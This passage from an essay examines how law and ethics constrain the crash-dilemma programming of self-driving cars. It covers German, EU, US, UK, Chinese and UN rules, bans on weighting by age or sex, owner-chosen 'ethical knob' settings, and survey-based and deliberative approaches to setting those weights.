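Parliament left out the rest of the ninth rule. Section 1e neither forbids offsetting victims nor requires the car to save the greater number, as the legal scholar Kirchmair (2023) points out in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. A 2022 decree filled a different gap by forbidding self-driving cars to rank the protection of people outside the car below that of the people inside. A Mercedes representative had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. The decree, the Bundesministerium für Digitales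 und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), remains in force, and parliament last amended it in May 2026.

### Whether a car may count its victims

If the state may not shoot down a plane to save a full stadium, it is not obvious that the state may allow or require a car to hit one person to save five. The members of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving saw this problem but couldn't fully agree on a solution.

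The members began by distinguishing the car from the plane. When engineers write the car's software, nobody knows whom it will hit. If programming it to minimise victims lowers the risk to every road user equally, doing so is in everyone's interest at that point, including the person the car later kills. The members compared this with compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom no one can identify beforehand. Yet they refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They added that when several people are already in imminent danger, it seems reasonable to choose the course that will kill the fewest, and they recommended further study.

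The vaccination argument depends on how often each person would be in the larger group. Suppose a car is heading for five people and could swerve towards one, and whoever it hits dies. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a 5 in 6 chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a 1 in 6 chance if it swerves. But a man who usually walks alone might be the lone pedestrian in 70% of such situations. Minimising victims would raise his chance of dying from 30% to 70%. The rule benefits only people who would be in the larger group more than half the time, so it doesn't reduce everyone's risk, let alone by the same amount.

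If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, the man would probably still gain overall, because the cars would prevent so many ordinary crashes. A defender might make this point, but the same reasoning would permit a weight for age. If the cars cut everyone's risk by 80%, an older pedestrian would still be safer than today even if the cars slightly favoured children over him. The overall gain in safety therefore doesn't establish that each rule is fair.

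Kirchmair defends counting lives on different grounds. He argues that shooting down an airliner almost certainly kills the passengers, whereas a swerving car only makes one person's injury more likely and another's less likely. He cites the Finogenov case, in which the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Russian forces could use gas to end a hostage-taking in a Moscow theatre, because the hostages had a real chance of surviving it. He concedes that the gas was meant to save the hostages themselves, whereas swerving towards a pedestrian on the pavement is not meant to save that pedestrian. In his view, the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights neither forbids nor requires saving the greater number, and a state that lets the larger group die must also justify its choice.

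Uncertainty can also count against swerving. The Federal Constitutional Court treated the minister's doubtful information as a further reason against shooting down the plane, since it might not be a weapon after all. A car's sensors can be wrong too. Kirchmair himself mentions an image-recognition system that mistook an apple for an iPod because the apple had a sticker reading "i pod". If a car mistook a poster of five people on a van for real people, it could swerve and hit a pedestrian without saving anyone.

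The pedestrian's death would do nothing to save the five, just as the passengers' deaths would have done nothing to save people on the ground, who would have been saved by the destruction of the plane. The judges nevertheless held that the state would be treating the passengers as objects, so the two cases can't be distinguished by arguing that the car doesn't use the pedestrian as a means. The judges reached this conclusion about people who were almost certain to die anyway, so it should apply with greater force to a pedestrian who would otherwise have survived.

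The 2006 ruling is therefore easiest to reconcile with a car that compares numbers only among people who are already in danger. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop and will kill someone whether he goes straight ahead, left or right. If a self-driving car in his position steers toward the fewest people, it doesn't endanger a safe person for the sake of others. Swerving onto an occupied pavement to save a group in the road is much harder to defend in Germany. No court has decided the question and section 1e doesn't address it, so manufacturers have to guess what the law allows.

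### The United States: the state and the carmaker

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Courts hold the federal government to nearly the same standard through the Fifth Amendment. They judge some distinctions more strictly than others, so the chance that a weight required by state law would survive a court challenge would depend heavily on what it measured.

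| Weight in a state-mandated setting | What the state would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Race | That the weight is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Almost certainly void |
| Sex | An "exceedingly persuasive" justification | Probably void |
| Age | A rational connection to a legitimate aim | Could survive |
| Disability | A rational connection, which mere prejudice doesn't provide | Uncertain |

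The Supreme Court explained its leniency about age in 1976, when it let Massachusetts retire state police officers at 50. It reasoned that everyone who lives long enough reaches old age, so older people are not a separate group in the way that a racial minority is. This reasoning applies rather well to crashes. A weight that favours children would give everyone more protection early in life and less later. Most people might accept that exchange if they were offered it at birth, but someone who is already 70 when the state introduces the weight would lose protection without having benefited as a child.

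A challenger could reply that courts strictly review any distinction that burdens a fundamental right, and that few rights are more fundamental than life. No court seems to have ruled on this for self-driving cars, so it would be rash to assume that courts would uphold a weight for age.

The amendment doesn't bind a private carmaker. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that an electricity company was not acting as the state merely because the state licensed and heavily regulated it. A robotaxi permit probably wouldn't turn a company into an arm of the state either. Federal and state laws against discrimination by businesses mostly protect employees and customers, and a pedestrian is neither. She could sue over a defective design, and a jury might be harsh with a company that had ranked her by sex, but she would first have to find out about the ranking.

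Traffic law didn't close this gap either. Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas in the United States. Arizona's 2021 law, for instance, requires a car to enter a condition that reduces the risk of a crash if its driving system fails, but doesn't require it to treat possible victims equally.

If Arizona required cars to follow its residents' mean ethical values, and these gave extra weight to women, a man could challenge the law under the Fourteenth Amendment, but he couldn't use the amendment against a manufacturer that copied the same weights from the survey on its own initiative. Anyone who thinks ranking people this way is wrong in itself should want a statute like section 1e, which applies to the manufacturer whether or not the state chose the weights.

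### European, British, Chinese and UN rules

The European Union has adopted a similar ban. Annex II of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as Kirchmair quotes it, prohibits weighting lives by personal characteristics when the car can't avoid putting one life or another at risk. Manufacturers also may not prioritise the protection of the car's occupants over that of people outside it. The annex requires the car to minimise risks, but it's unclear whether this means steering towards a smaller group to save a larger one.

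The regulation is in force, and its latest consolidated version is dated 24 March 2026. The European Commission last amended it through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*, the amendment sets requirements for cars that park themselves, so it probably did not change the rules on dilemmas. Few cars have had to meet those rules so far. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, cites a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year, which the EU is lifting first for valet parking.

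Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more general. It requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for safer roads overall. The Act doesn't ban the use of personal characteristics, as Germany does, and its safety standard doesn't imply such a ban, because careful and competent drivers have no settled rule about whom to hit. Under the Equality Act 2010, however, ministers would have to consider the effects on people of different ages, sexes and races. The government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025. At the time, it planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

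China's science ministry issued ethical guidance on developing driving automation in July 2025. Such guidance can influence developers and the committees that review their work, but it doesn't give a pedestrian a right she could enforce in court. It therefore protects her less firmly than a statute would, whatever it recommends about choosing between people.

Governments at the United Nations adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems at a session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers cars, buses and lorries. A new UN regulation normally takes effect about six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, unless more than a fifth of them object, so this one is unlikely to bind anyone before 2027. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, reports that experts from China, Japan, the United States, Canada and the European Commission spoke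 in support of the process that produced it. But general safety requirements can't replace a ban on ranking people, because a car that very rarely crashes may still favour men over women when it does.

### How a legal filter changes the weights

A legal filter can delete a weight, cap it, or put a rule above all the weights. Suppose a car can't stop in time. If it stays in its lane, it has a 60% chance of killing a child who has run into the road. If it swerves, it has a 70% chance of killing an adult on the pavement. To isolate the effect of age, suppose everyone has a basic weight of 10 and a survey has found an extra weight of 4 for children. The car takes the option with the lower score.

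| Filter | Extra weight for a child | Score for staying in lane | Score for swerving | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | Swerves towards the adult |
| Cap of 2 | 2 | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 | 7 | Swerves towards the adult |
| Cap of 1 | 1 | 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 | 7 | Stays in its lane |
| Delete age | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 7 | Stays in its lane |

Deleting age reverses the car's choice. It now stays in its lane and endangers the child, because staying is slightly less likely to kill someone than swerving. Most people in the survey wanted the car to protect her, and any extra weight on her life above about 1.7 would make it swerve.

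German law doesn't allow a cap as a compromise on age, because section 1e bans any weighting by personal characteristics. An American state might choose a cap to make its setting easier to defend. The German and European rules on occupants work like a cap on a ratio, because a passenger may not be given more weight than a person outside the car. A manufacturer may weight the two equally or favour the person outside, but it can't sell a car that favours its passengers, which many buyers told Bonnefon and colleagues they preferred.

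Putting a rule above the weights has a larger effect. Suppose five children have run into the road and the filter has already deleted age. Staying in the lane scores 0.6 × 50 = 30 and swerving still scores 7, so the car swerves. A rule in the spirit of the German commission might say that the car must never steer towards someone who has no part in the traffic. The software would discard every option that breaks this rule before comparing any scores. That rules out swerving, so the car would stay in its lane, even if there were fifty children. Engineers also need a fallback for cases in which every option breaks the rule, which is usually to compare the scores anyway.

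Researchers should estimate the weight for age first and delete it afterwards. If they leave age out from the start, the model attributes part of the respondents' preference for children to other traits that children tend to share.

Suppose respondents care only about age and give a child an extra weight of 4, and the scenarios also record each pedestrian's height. If 80% of the short pedestrians are children but only 10% of the tall ones are, a model without age will give short people an extra weight of roughly 4 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 2.8. Removing age from the list of features would therefore leave most of its effect in the model.

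### Proxies

Height is a proxy for age in this example, a feature that stands in for one the law forbids using. Walking speed is also a proxy for age, because older people walk more slowly on average. A car that gave slow pedestrians less weight would mostly be giving older people less weight, whatever its makers intended. A wheelchair or a white cane reveals a disability even more directly.

Engineers can't hide these features from the car. It needs a man's walking speed to predict where he will be in two seconds, and it has to detect a wheelchair to predict that the person using it won't step onto a kerb. The filter should therefore let the car use walking speed to estimate the chance of hitting him, but not to decide how much hitting him matters.

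That distinction becomes harder to draw with injuries. At the same impact speed, an 80-year-old man is more likely to die than a 30-year-old woman. Suppose the car estimates his risk of death at 60% and hers at 40%, and gives both lives a weight of 10. Multiplying risk by weight gives 6 for him and 4 for her, so the car steers towards her. It has given their lives equal weight, but the outcome still depends on her physical constitution, which the German commission listed among the forbidden features. But under the EU rules, manufacturers should also make the car take road users' vulnerability into account.

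A cautious manufacturer could program its cars with one injury estimate for all pedestrians, another for cyclists and a third for people in cars. The cars would then account for how much physical protection each group has, but not for how frail each person is. As a result, they would sometimes choose the option more likely to kill someone.

A weight for crossing lawfully is also a partial proxy for age, because young children break traffic rules more often than adults. German civil law doesn't hold children under ten liable for damage they negligently cause in accidents with cars. A setting that gave less weight to pedestrians who cross unlawfully would penalise a seven-year-old for conduct the civil code excuses. To exempt her, the car would have to detect her age and act on it, which section 1e appears to forbid. The simplest solution is to remove the weight for lawful crossing too, although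 many people think responsibility should count.

Inspectors can look for proxies by running a simulated crash twice and changing only who is at risk. In the first run, the car has to hit either an adult or a child, and it hits the adult. In the second, another adult replaces the child, in the same place and moving at the same speed. If the car now hits the replacement, age or something like it has affected the choice. This test works even on a learned system with no list of weights. Inspectors still have to decide whether to keep the injury risk constant too, which brings back the question about frailty.

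### Who may overrule a majority

Surveys repeated every five years might find the same preference for sparing children among men and women and in every region, and the filter would still remove it. Critics can fairly ask who gave anyone the right to remove it. Eight judges signed the 2006 ruling, and a minister chose the fourteen members of the Ethics Commission. Judges and experts also disagree about rights and settle the disagreement by voting, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has stressed, so it isn't clear why their majority should override the public's.

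Kirchmair raises a milder version of this complaint. He notes that most lay people would save the greater number, while most German legal scholars would forbid a car to do so, and he asks whether morality exists only in the "ivory tower" of ethical theory. He argues that a car's programming should be acceptable to most people, though he doesn't think surveys alone can decide it.

The usual reply is that a constitution is itself an agreement to limit majorities. People who don't know which future votes they will lose have good reason to exempt some things from voting. Voters who lose an election can try again in four years, but a weight for age would put older pedestrians at a disadvantage in every crash where it affected the outcome, and their position wouldn't improve as they aged. Elections also settle disputes fairly only if voters count as equals, so a majority that uses one to give some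 voters less protection undermines its own authority.

This reply is only partly convincing for Germany. The state parliaments approved the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, in 1949 without a referendum, and no majority can amend the principles of its Article 1. Hardly any living German has agreed to those principles in the ordinary sense. Americans can in theory change the Fourteenth Amendment, but they would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

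The reply is much stronger for the ban on personal characteristics. An elected parliament passed section 1e and could repeal the ban on ranking people by age with an ordinary majority, unless judges found that the constitution required the ban. The ban is therefore one democratic decision limiting the use of another. But the constitution doesn't mention whether cars may save the greater number, and parliament avoided the question, so a filter that deleted the weight for numbers would rest mainly on how scholars interpret dignity. On that question, a large and lasting majority has a stronger claim to be heard, perhaps after citizens have discussed the arguments.

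Researchers could also measure whether people accept equal rights as a limit on majority preferences. They would ask whom the car should spare and, separately, whether a majority should be able to make cars rank people by age, sex or race. A respondent who would spare a child over an adult might still refuse to give majorities that power, just as she might vote for a party without wanting it to abolish the opposition.

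## The case for letting each owner choose

A law can forbid cars to rank people by age or sex and still leave open whether a car should sacrifice its own passenger to save two people in the road. A society that can't agree on this could let each owner decide, much as countries that couldn't agree on religion came to let each citizen choose a church. Nobody would have to win a vote or buy a car whose ethics she rejects. The obvious difficulty is that an owner's choice of settings could kill other people, which a choice of church is unlikely to do.

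### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) worked out the best-known version of this idea in *The Ethical Knob*. They imagine a knob with three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people. In impartial mode, every life counts the same and the car saves the greater number, breaking ties with a default or a random choice. In egoistic mode, it always protects its passengers. A passenger could change the setting before each trip, for instance when she has a child on board.

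Outcomes in an emergency are rarely certain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob. The passenger picks a weight *x* between 0 and 1 for her own life, and a person outside the car gets 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each person's weight by the chance that an option will kill them, then takes the option with the lower score. At *x* = 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as a pedestrian's. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is only 70%, staying scores 0.28 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve.

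If the owner turns the knob further, to *x* = 0.95, the car will accept a pedestrian's certain death rather than expose its passenger to a risk of more than about 5%. At *x* = 0.99, the limit is about 1%. Contissa and colleagues doubt that such settings would be legal, and they leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. A society that adopts the knob therefore still has to agree on its limit. In the European Union, where manufacturers may not put a car's occupants ahead of people outside it, the knob would presumably have to stop at the impartial setting.

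### Millar's argument against designers

Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Canada, argues that designers have no authority to decide for users how a car should respond to a moral dilemma. His example, in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), is the tunnel problem. A child trips and falls in front of a narrow tunnel on a mountain road, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its only passenger. Millar thinks the problem has no correct answer and is an end-of-life decision for the passenger. In a hospital, a dying patient decides whether she wants resuscitation, and doctors who ignored her wishes would be acting paternalistically. Millar thinks engineers also act paternalistically if they fix the car's response without asking the passenger. A very old passenger might prefer to die so that the child can live, but she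 couldn't make that choice in a car programmed always to stay on course.

Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making*, argues that designers should consult users about the gravest choices and settle the minor ones themselves. He borrows this rule of proportion from medicine, where a nurse can make many decisions within a course of treatment the patient has agreed to, but changing the course requires new consent. A commentary from the Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that Millar also doesn't think owners should be free to choose whatever setting they like.

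Millar cites a poll in which 77% of respondents denied that engineers have the moral authority to decide the tunnel problem. According to Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), just over 110 readers took part, 93 of them men. Among all respondents, 44% wanted the passenger to decide, 33% wanted lawmakers to, and 12% chose manufacturers or designers. The 77% seems to be the sum of the first two figures, but those who chose lawmakers presumably want one setting for everyone. The poll is therefore better evidence against letting designers decide than for letting owners decide.

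The medical comparison supports only the altruistic half of the knob. A patient may refuse a ventilator, but she may not take one from the patient in the next bed. Similarly, a passenger has a strong claim to choose the altruistic setting, since she is giving up her own safety, but a much weaker claim to have the car protect her at the child's expense. The philosopher Tomislav Bracanović makes a similar point about consent in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. A customer can assume that a delivery driver agrees to bring him a pizza, but not that the driver agrees to be run over to keep the customer's car from hitting a truck.

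Bracanović also rejects a mandatory setting, because the state would be making a moral choice for people and using some of them merely as means to save others. He wants cars to have no rules for choosing between lives. But a car without such rules would still have to do something in the tunnel, and if it braked in its lane, it would kill the child every time.

### Who is liable

Millar wants owners who choose a setting to be morally responsible for that choice. Contissa and colleagues examine what this would mean in law. Many legal systems recognise a defence called state of necessity, which excuses someone who harms another person to escape a present danger of serious injury. It applies as long as she didn't cause the danger, couldn't otherwise avoid it and did no harm out of proportion to it. The table gives Contissa and colleagues' conclusions for a car that stays on course in three dilemmas.

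| If the car swerves, it kills | If it stays, it kills | Human driver | Programmer | Passenger with a knob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passer-by | Several pedestrians | Can argue that she only let them die | Doubtful defence, having chosen the deaths in advance | Knob has no effect, and the car should swerve |
| Its passenger | One pedestrian | Necessity excuses her | Depends on the country | Necessity may excuse her |
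| Its passenger | Several pedestrians | Necessity excuses her | No defence in any country | Necessity may excuse her |

The programmer has a weaker necessity defence than the driver because her own life is not in danger, and countries differ on whether necessity covers saving a third person. The knob returns the decision to a passenger who is in danger. The passenger might still have to pay damages, and insurers would probably charge more for egoistic settings. The manufacturer would have much the same duties as for an ordinary car, but it would be liable along with the passenger if it built a knob with illegal settings.

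The necessity defence seems weaker for the passenger than the table suggests. Contissa and colleagues hold that she can't claim merely to have let people die, because she chose the setting before the trip. But choosing in advance also makes it harder to argue that she acted in the face of a present danger, since nothing threatens her when she turns the knob. Proportion is another problem at the egoistic end. If she values her life at 99 times a stranger's, the car will kill a pedestrian to spare her a 2% risk of death, and Contissa and colleagues wonder whether necessity could cover that.

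### How self-protection can leave everyone less safe

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) argue that the state should impose one setting on all cars. Their rule, as quoted by Bracanović, is to minimise the harm for everyone affected. They believe free choice would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off if they all act selfishly.

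Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their numerical example. Two cars, one carrying one person and the other carrying two, are about to collide, and the people in only one car can survive. If the law requires the cars to minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If each car protects its own occupants and either is equally likely to succeed, an average of 1.5 people die. Someone who doesn't know which seat she will be in has a one-in-three chance of dying under the mandatory setting and a one-in-two chance under the selfish settings.

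That explains why everyone might welcome a mandatory setting, but not why people would fail to choose it on their own. Suppose a region of a million people has one dilemma a year, in which a car can save either its only passenger or two pedestrians. Everyone is equally likely to be in any of the three positions. Each year, an owner called Johanna therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of being the passenger and a two-in-a-million chance of being one of the pedestrians. The table gives her yearly risk of death in a dilemma, followed by the average risk for everyone else, both in chances per million. The figures are invented.

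| | Everyone else chooses impartial | Everyone else chooses egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna chooses impartial | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Johanna chooses egoistic | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

Johanna cuts her risk by one in a million if she chooses the egoistic setting, whatever the others do. But if everyone reasons as she does, they all face a risk of two in a million instead of one. Gogoll and Müller think that even people who start with a moral setting would eventually switch, once they realised that selfish owners were taking advantage of them.

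The numbers depend on more people being outside the car than inside it. With one passenger and one pedestrian, the same number of people die under either setting. With two passengers and one pedestrian, both settings protect the passengers. The argument also assumes that people move between the roles. A man who drives everywhere and never walks would face some risk from his own car under an impartial mandate and none if everyone chose the egoistic setting, so the mandate would make him worse off. A child who walks to school and owns no car would gain from it. Where roles are this fixed, people's interests conflict and the mandate no longer benefits everyone.

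Gogoll and Müller also assume that a selfish setting costs its owner nothing. If insurers had to pay £2 million for each death, Johanna's egoistic setting would cost her insurer about £4 a year on average, while the protection it gave her would be worth £2 if she valued her own life at the same amount. If the insurer passed on the cost, she would be better off with the impartial setting. In slides that share the title of their paper, Contissa and colleagues describe a preliminary computer simulation of 1,000 cars that adjust their knobs over 1,000 rounds. The cars quickly became egoistic when selfish settings cost little, but became altruistic when those settings cost a lot. A government could therefore leave the choice to owners and still get most of the effect of a mandate, though £4 a year would do little to deter a worried parent.

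Surveys could test two more assumptions, that most owners would choose the egoistic setting and that as many people would buy self-driving cars with a mandate as without one. If fewer people bought them under a mandate, it could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

### What Americans wanted others to buy

The six American surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, with 1,928 participants, support the first assumption. In one, 182 people rated the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85. In another, 267 people divided 100 points among several kinds of car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

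Most participants didn't want the government to solve the problem for them. Bonnefon and colleagues asked 376 people whether the law should enforce such sacrifices. Agreement was highest when a self-driving car could save ten people, but the average was still probably between 33 and 46 on a 100-point scale. In their last survey, of 393 people, support for regulation was also below the midpoint, and participants were much less willing to buy a regulated car than an unregulated one.

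These answers support Gogoll and Müller's diagnosis but make their remedy look unpopular. Klampfer (2022) argues in *Ethical and Political Dilemmas of Programming Autonomous Vehicles* that the problem can in principle be solved if society is willing to limit consumer choice, but many of these Americans apparently weren't. However, the surveys described a passenger's certain death, and people may have been more protective of themselves than they would be if the risk were small. In a representative German survey about ordinary traffic, Krügel found that people were willing to accept some risk to benefit other road users.

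Bonnefon and colleagues compared regulated cars with unregulated ones, which is not quite the same as comparing a mandatory ethical setting with a personal one. A participant who preferred the unregulated car may have imagined one that would always protect her, rather than one that let her choose the setting.

### Buyers in the United Kingdom and Japan

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, looked at personal settings more directly. They ran the same online survey in the United Kingdom in April and May 2021 and in Japan the following winter, and analysed 186 British and 346 Japanese responses. Participants imagined that in ten years self-driving cars would cost the same as ordinary cars and be much safer. They first rated how likely they were to buy one. Then they chose whether the car's program should save the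 most lives, save the occupants, save the pedestrians or pick at random, and said how likely they were to buy a car if everyone had to use the same program.

When asked which program all cars should have, 55.3% of the British participants chose the one that saves the most lives, and 54.6% of the Japanese participants chose the one that saves pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that the Japanese answers may reflect a stronger sense of social responsibility, recent publicity about elderly drivers hitting pedestrians, or lower car ownership.

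| | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Would choose to buy "save the most" | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Would choose to buy "save the occupants" | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Would choose to buy "save the pedestrians" | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Would choose "save the occupants" if a young relative often rode in the car | 57% | 40.2% |
| Would choose "save the pedestrians" if a young relative often walked | 50% | 74.3% |
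| Likely to buy when no program was specified | 74% | 82% |
| Likely to buy if "save the occupants" were compulsory | 47% | not reported |
| Likely to buy if "save the pedestrians" were compulsory | not reported | 60% |

When they had no relative to think about, fewer than a quarter of participants in either country chose the car that protects its occupants. If 23% of the owners in Johanna's region were egoistic and the rest impartial, the average risk would be 1.23 in a million, not far above the 1 in a million under a mandate. But 57% of British participants wanted to protect a young relative in the car, and if that share of owners were egoistic, the average risk would be 1.57 in a million. So the strength of Gogoll and Müller's argument may depend on whether buyers are thinking of their children when they choose.

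People in both countries were less willing to buy a self-driving car under every compulsory program. Takaguchi and colleagues call this a utility paradox, because a rule meant to save the most lives could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. They conclude that letting owners choose their own setting would probably lead the most people to buy self-driving cars, and so save the most lives, at least at first.

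Letting owners choose could prevent many deaths by persuading more people to buy self-driving cars. About 23% of the British participants were undecided or unlikely to buy a car with any of the three programs, which leaves 77% who would buy at least one. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars would prevent 90% of them if they made up all the traffic, and proportionally fewer at lower uptake. At 47% uptake, 577 people would still die each year, and at 77%, 307 would. Selfish settings would have to cause 270 extra deaths a year to cancel the benefit of higher uptake, which seems unlikely if dilemmas are rare.

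### How far to trust the answers

The 77% is an inference, however, because Takaguchi and colleagues never asked people how likely they were to buy a car with a personal setting. The 74% and 82% come from a question that participants answered before they read about the three programs, so some of the later fall may have come simply from having to think about fatal crashes. Participants who said they would buy the car that saves occupants, for example, were also imagining that every other car did the same. Under personal settings, they would share the road with cars set in ways they disliked.

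Takaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that what people say they will buy is weak evidence of what they will buy. Participants also chose between pairs of cars with different programs and prices, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much each program was worth to participants. For the British, they estimated that switching from "save the most" to "save the pedestrians" was as unwelcome as a price increase of £10,700. But the prices in the survey were £15,000, £19,000 and £23,000, so nobody faced a difference of more than £8,000, and the answers cannot directly support an estimate above that.

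The amount is also implausibly large for the safety it would buy. If a car lasts ten years and its setting changes the owner's risk of death by one in a million a year, as in Johanna's region, an owner who pays £10,700 for the safer setting values her life at about £1 billion. More likely, the participants were expressing moral approval or imagined that dilemmas were common. In a showroom, many would probably care more about price and range. A compulsory setting might then put off far fewer buyers than the survey suggests, which would weaken the case for a personal setting.

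The participants were also volunteers from online work platforms, not representative samples of either country. But the national difference fits earlier findings from the Moral Machine, so it is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Pedestrians and robotaxi passengers

Even if a personal setting sold more cars, the people those cars might hit would have no say in the setting. A girl walking to school would pass a hundred cars with different settings and not know which would protect her. Takaguchi and colleagues could reply that she benefits too. If people chose a policy without knowing whether they would be owners or pedestrians, they would choose the one that saved the most lives, which might be a personal setting while many people still drive manually.

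Once self-driving cars had replaced most other cars, the same reasoning would favour a mandate, because few reluctant buyers would be left to win over. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest switching to a mandate at that point as one option. The switch would be politically awkward, since the government would be taking away a setting that some owners had bought the car for. The researchers also mention subsidies, and estimate that about £4,000 a car might persuade Japanese buyers to accept a program that saves the most lives.

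Robotaxi passengers don't own the car, so letting owners choose its ethical settings gives them no choice. This matters more than it did in 2021, because so many driverless trips are now taxi rides. The company decides which cars to buy and how to program them, so private buyers' preferences have little influence on its fleet. Because the company is in no physical danger, it would be in the same position as the programmer in Contissa and colleagues' analysis and couldn't plead necessity as a passenger might.

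The company could put the knob in its app. Millar's argument would support this, since the passenger's life is still at stake, but two strangers sharing a ride might want opposite settings. Without a knob, the passenger can only choose between companies, which helps her only if her city has more than one and they publish their settings.

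## The case for public deliberation before any figure is used

A pedestrian has no say in a setting that an owner or a robotaxi company chooses. Her answer would count in a survey, but she wouldn't be asked for her reasons or have to listen to anyone who disagrees. Advocates of deliberation think both matter. They treat people's first answers as evidence to examine, and they don't expect a society to agree until its members have reasoned together.

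Suppose 60% of a region's residents say that a car should spare a lawful pedestrian rather than one crossing against the signal. Some of them may think that people who break rules should bear the risk. Others may be picturing a drunk adult, and would change their answer if someone reminded them how often young children run into the road. A pollster who turns the 60% into a weight gives both groups the same influence. After discussing the question, the residents might want a much smaller weight.

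### From one person's judgements to a society's

The usual model for this kind of reasoning is reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases to fit each other. She should make those judgements calmly and with knowledge of the facts. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of. The model grew out of a decision procedure that Rawls published in 1951.

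A woman might be certain that a car should hit a man of 50 rather than a child of 6, if it must hit one of them, because the child would lose more years of life. But on that principle the car should also hit a man of 35 rather than a man of 34, which strikes her as absurd, and a man rather than a woman of the same age, since women live longer on average. She can accept these consequences, drop the principle, or amend it so that only large differences count. Philosophers call the resulting equilibrium between her principles and her judgments wide if she has also considered rival theories and the relevant facts. Considering these makes her less likely to end up with a tidy version of her own prejudices, though she still could.

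Bergmann and colleagues extend the method to a whole society by requiring moral intuitions and ethical theories to fit with political norms as well. In their virtual-reality experiment, drivers hit one person rather than a group in 95.4% of trials. They think utilitarians and deontologists would both approve, since the car will hit someone in any case. The German ethics commission also cautiously allowed programming that reduces injuries. Because intuitions, theories and norms agree here, the researchers tentatively propose the number of victims as a basic criterion for programming cars.

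Bergmann and colleagues found that participants' choices didn't match the German commission's rules on age or pavements. About 90% of participants saved a child rather than an adult, which the rules forbid a car to do. In roughly 90% of trials, participants hit a lone pedestrian on the pavement to save a larger group in the road. In such cases, Bergmann and colleagues want society to discuss the reasons for the norm first, and to reconsider the norm if people's attitudes don't change much. Both the ban on using age and the public's wish to save children would therefore be open to revision. But they don't say how long the discussion should last or how much change would be enough, so a government that liked its norm could always claim that the public needed more time.

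The results also suggest that agreement may require compromise. Participants sacrificed themselves in 52% of trials even when only two pedestrians were at risk, but a fifth of participants never did so, however many people were in the road. One compromise might be for a car to favour its passengers unless sacrificing them would clearly save more lives. European law has since ruled this out by forbidding manufacturers to put occupants first.

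### Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) turn the idea into a procedure for making policy. They reject programming cars to match public attitudes, because majorities have held terrible views. They also reject the opposite proposal, from philosophers such as John Harris, to ignore surveys and rely on moral theory. They argue that leaving the public out would lead to "the tyranny of the unusual few", because theorists disagree with one another and base their theories partly on their own intuitions about cases.

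The procedure, CREP for short, begins with large surveys of public attitudes and, where possible, smaller citizens' juries, which can help show what people mean by their answers. Researchers then discard answers that change with the order or wording of the questions, and check that respondents represent the population, understood the choice and had time to think.

Researchers should also compare what people say with what they do. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. For cars, a small virtual-reality study could help correct the results of a large questionnaire. But this correction is risky because behaviour isn't always a better guide to moral belief. A driver who swerves into a pedestrian to save herself may be sure afterwards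 that she did wrong.

Next, ethically informed policymakers compare the screened preferences with several ethical theories. They could choose the theories most popular with the public or those that moral philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism. Savulescu and colleagues prefer the theories that philosophers take seriously, but they warn that a theory with no connection to public opinion would make the policy less legitimate. Unlike Rawls, they don't ask anyone to revise the theories. They want a defensible policy, which people can reach without settling whether utilitarianism is true.

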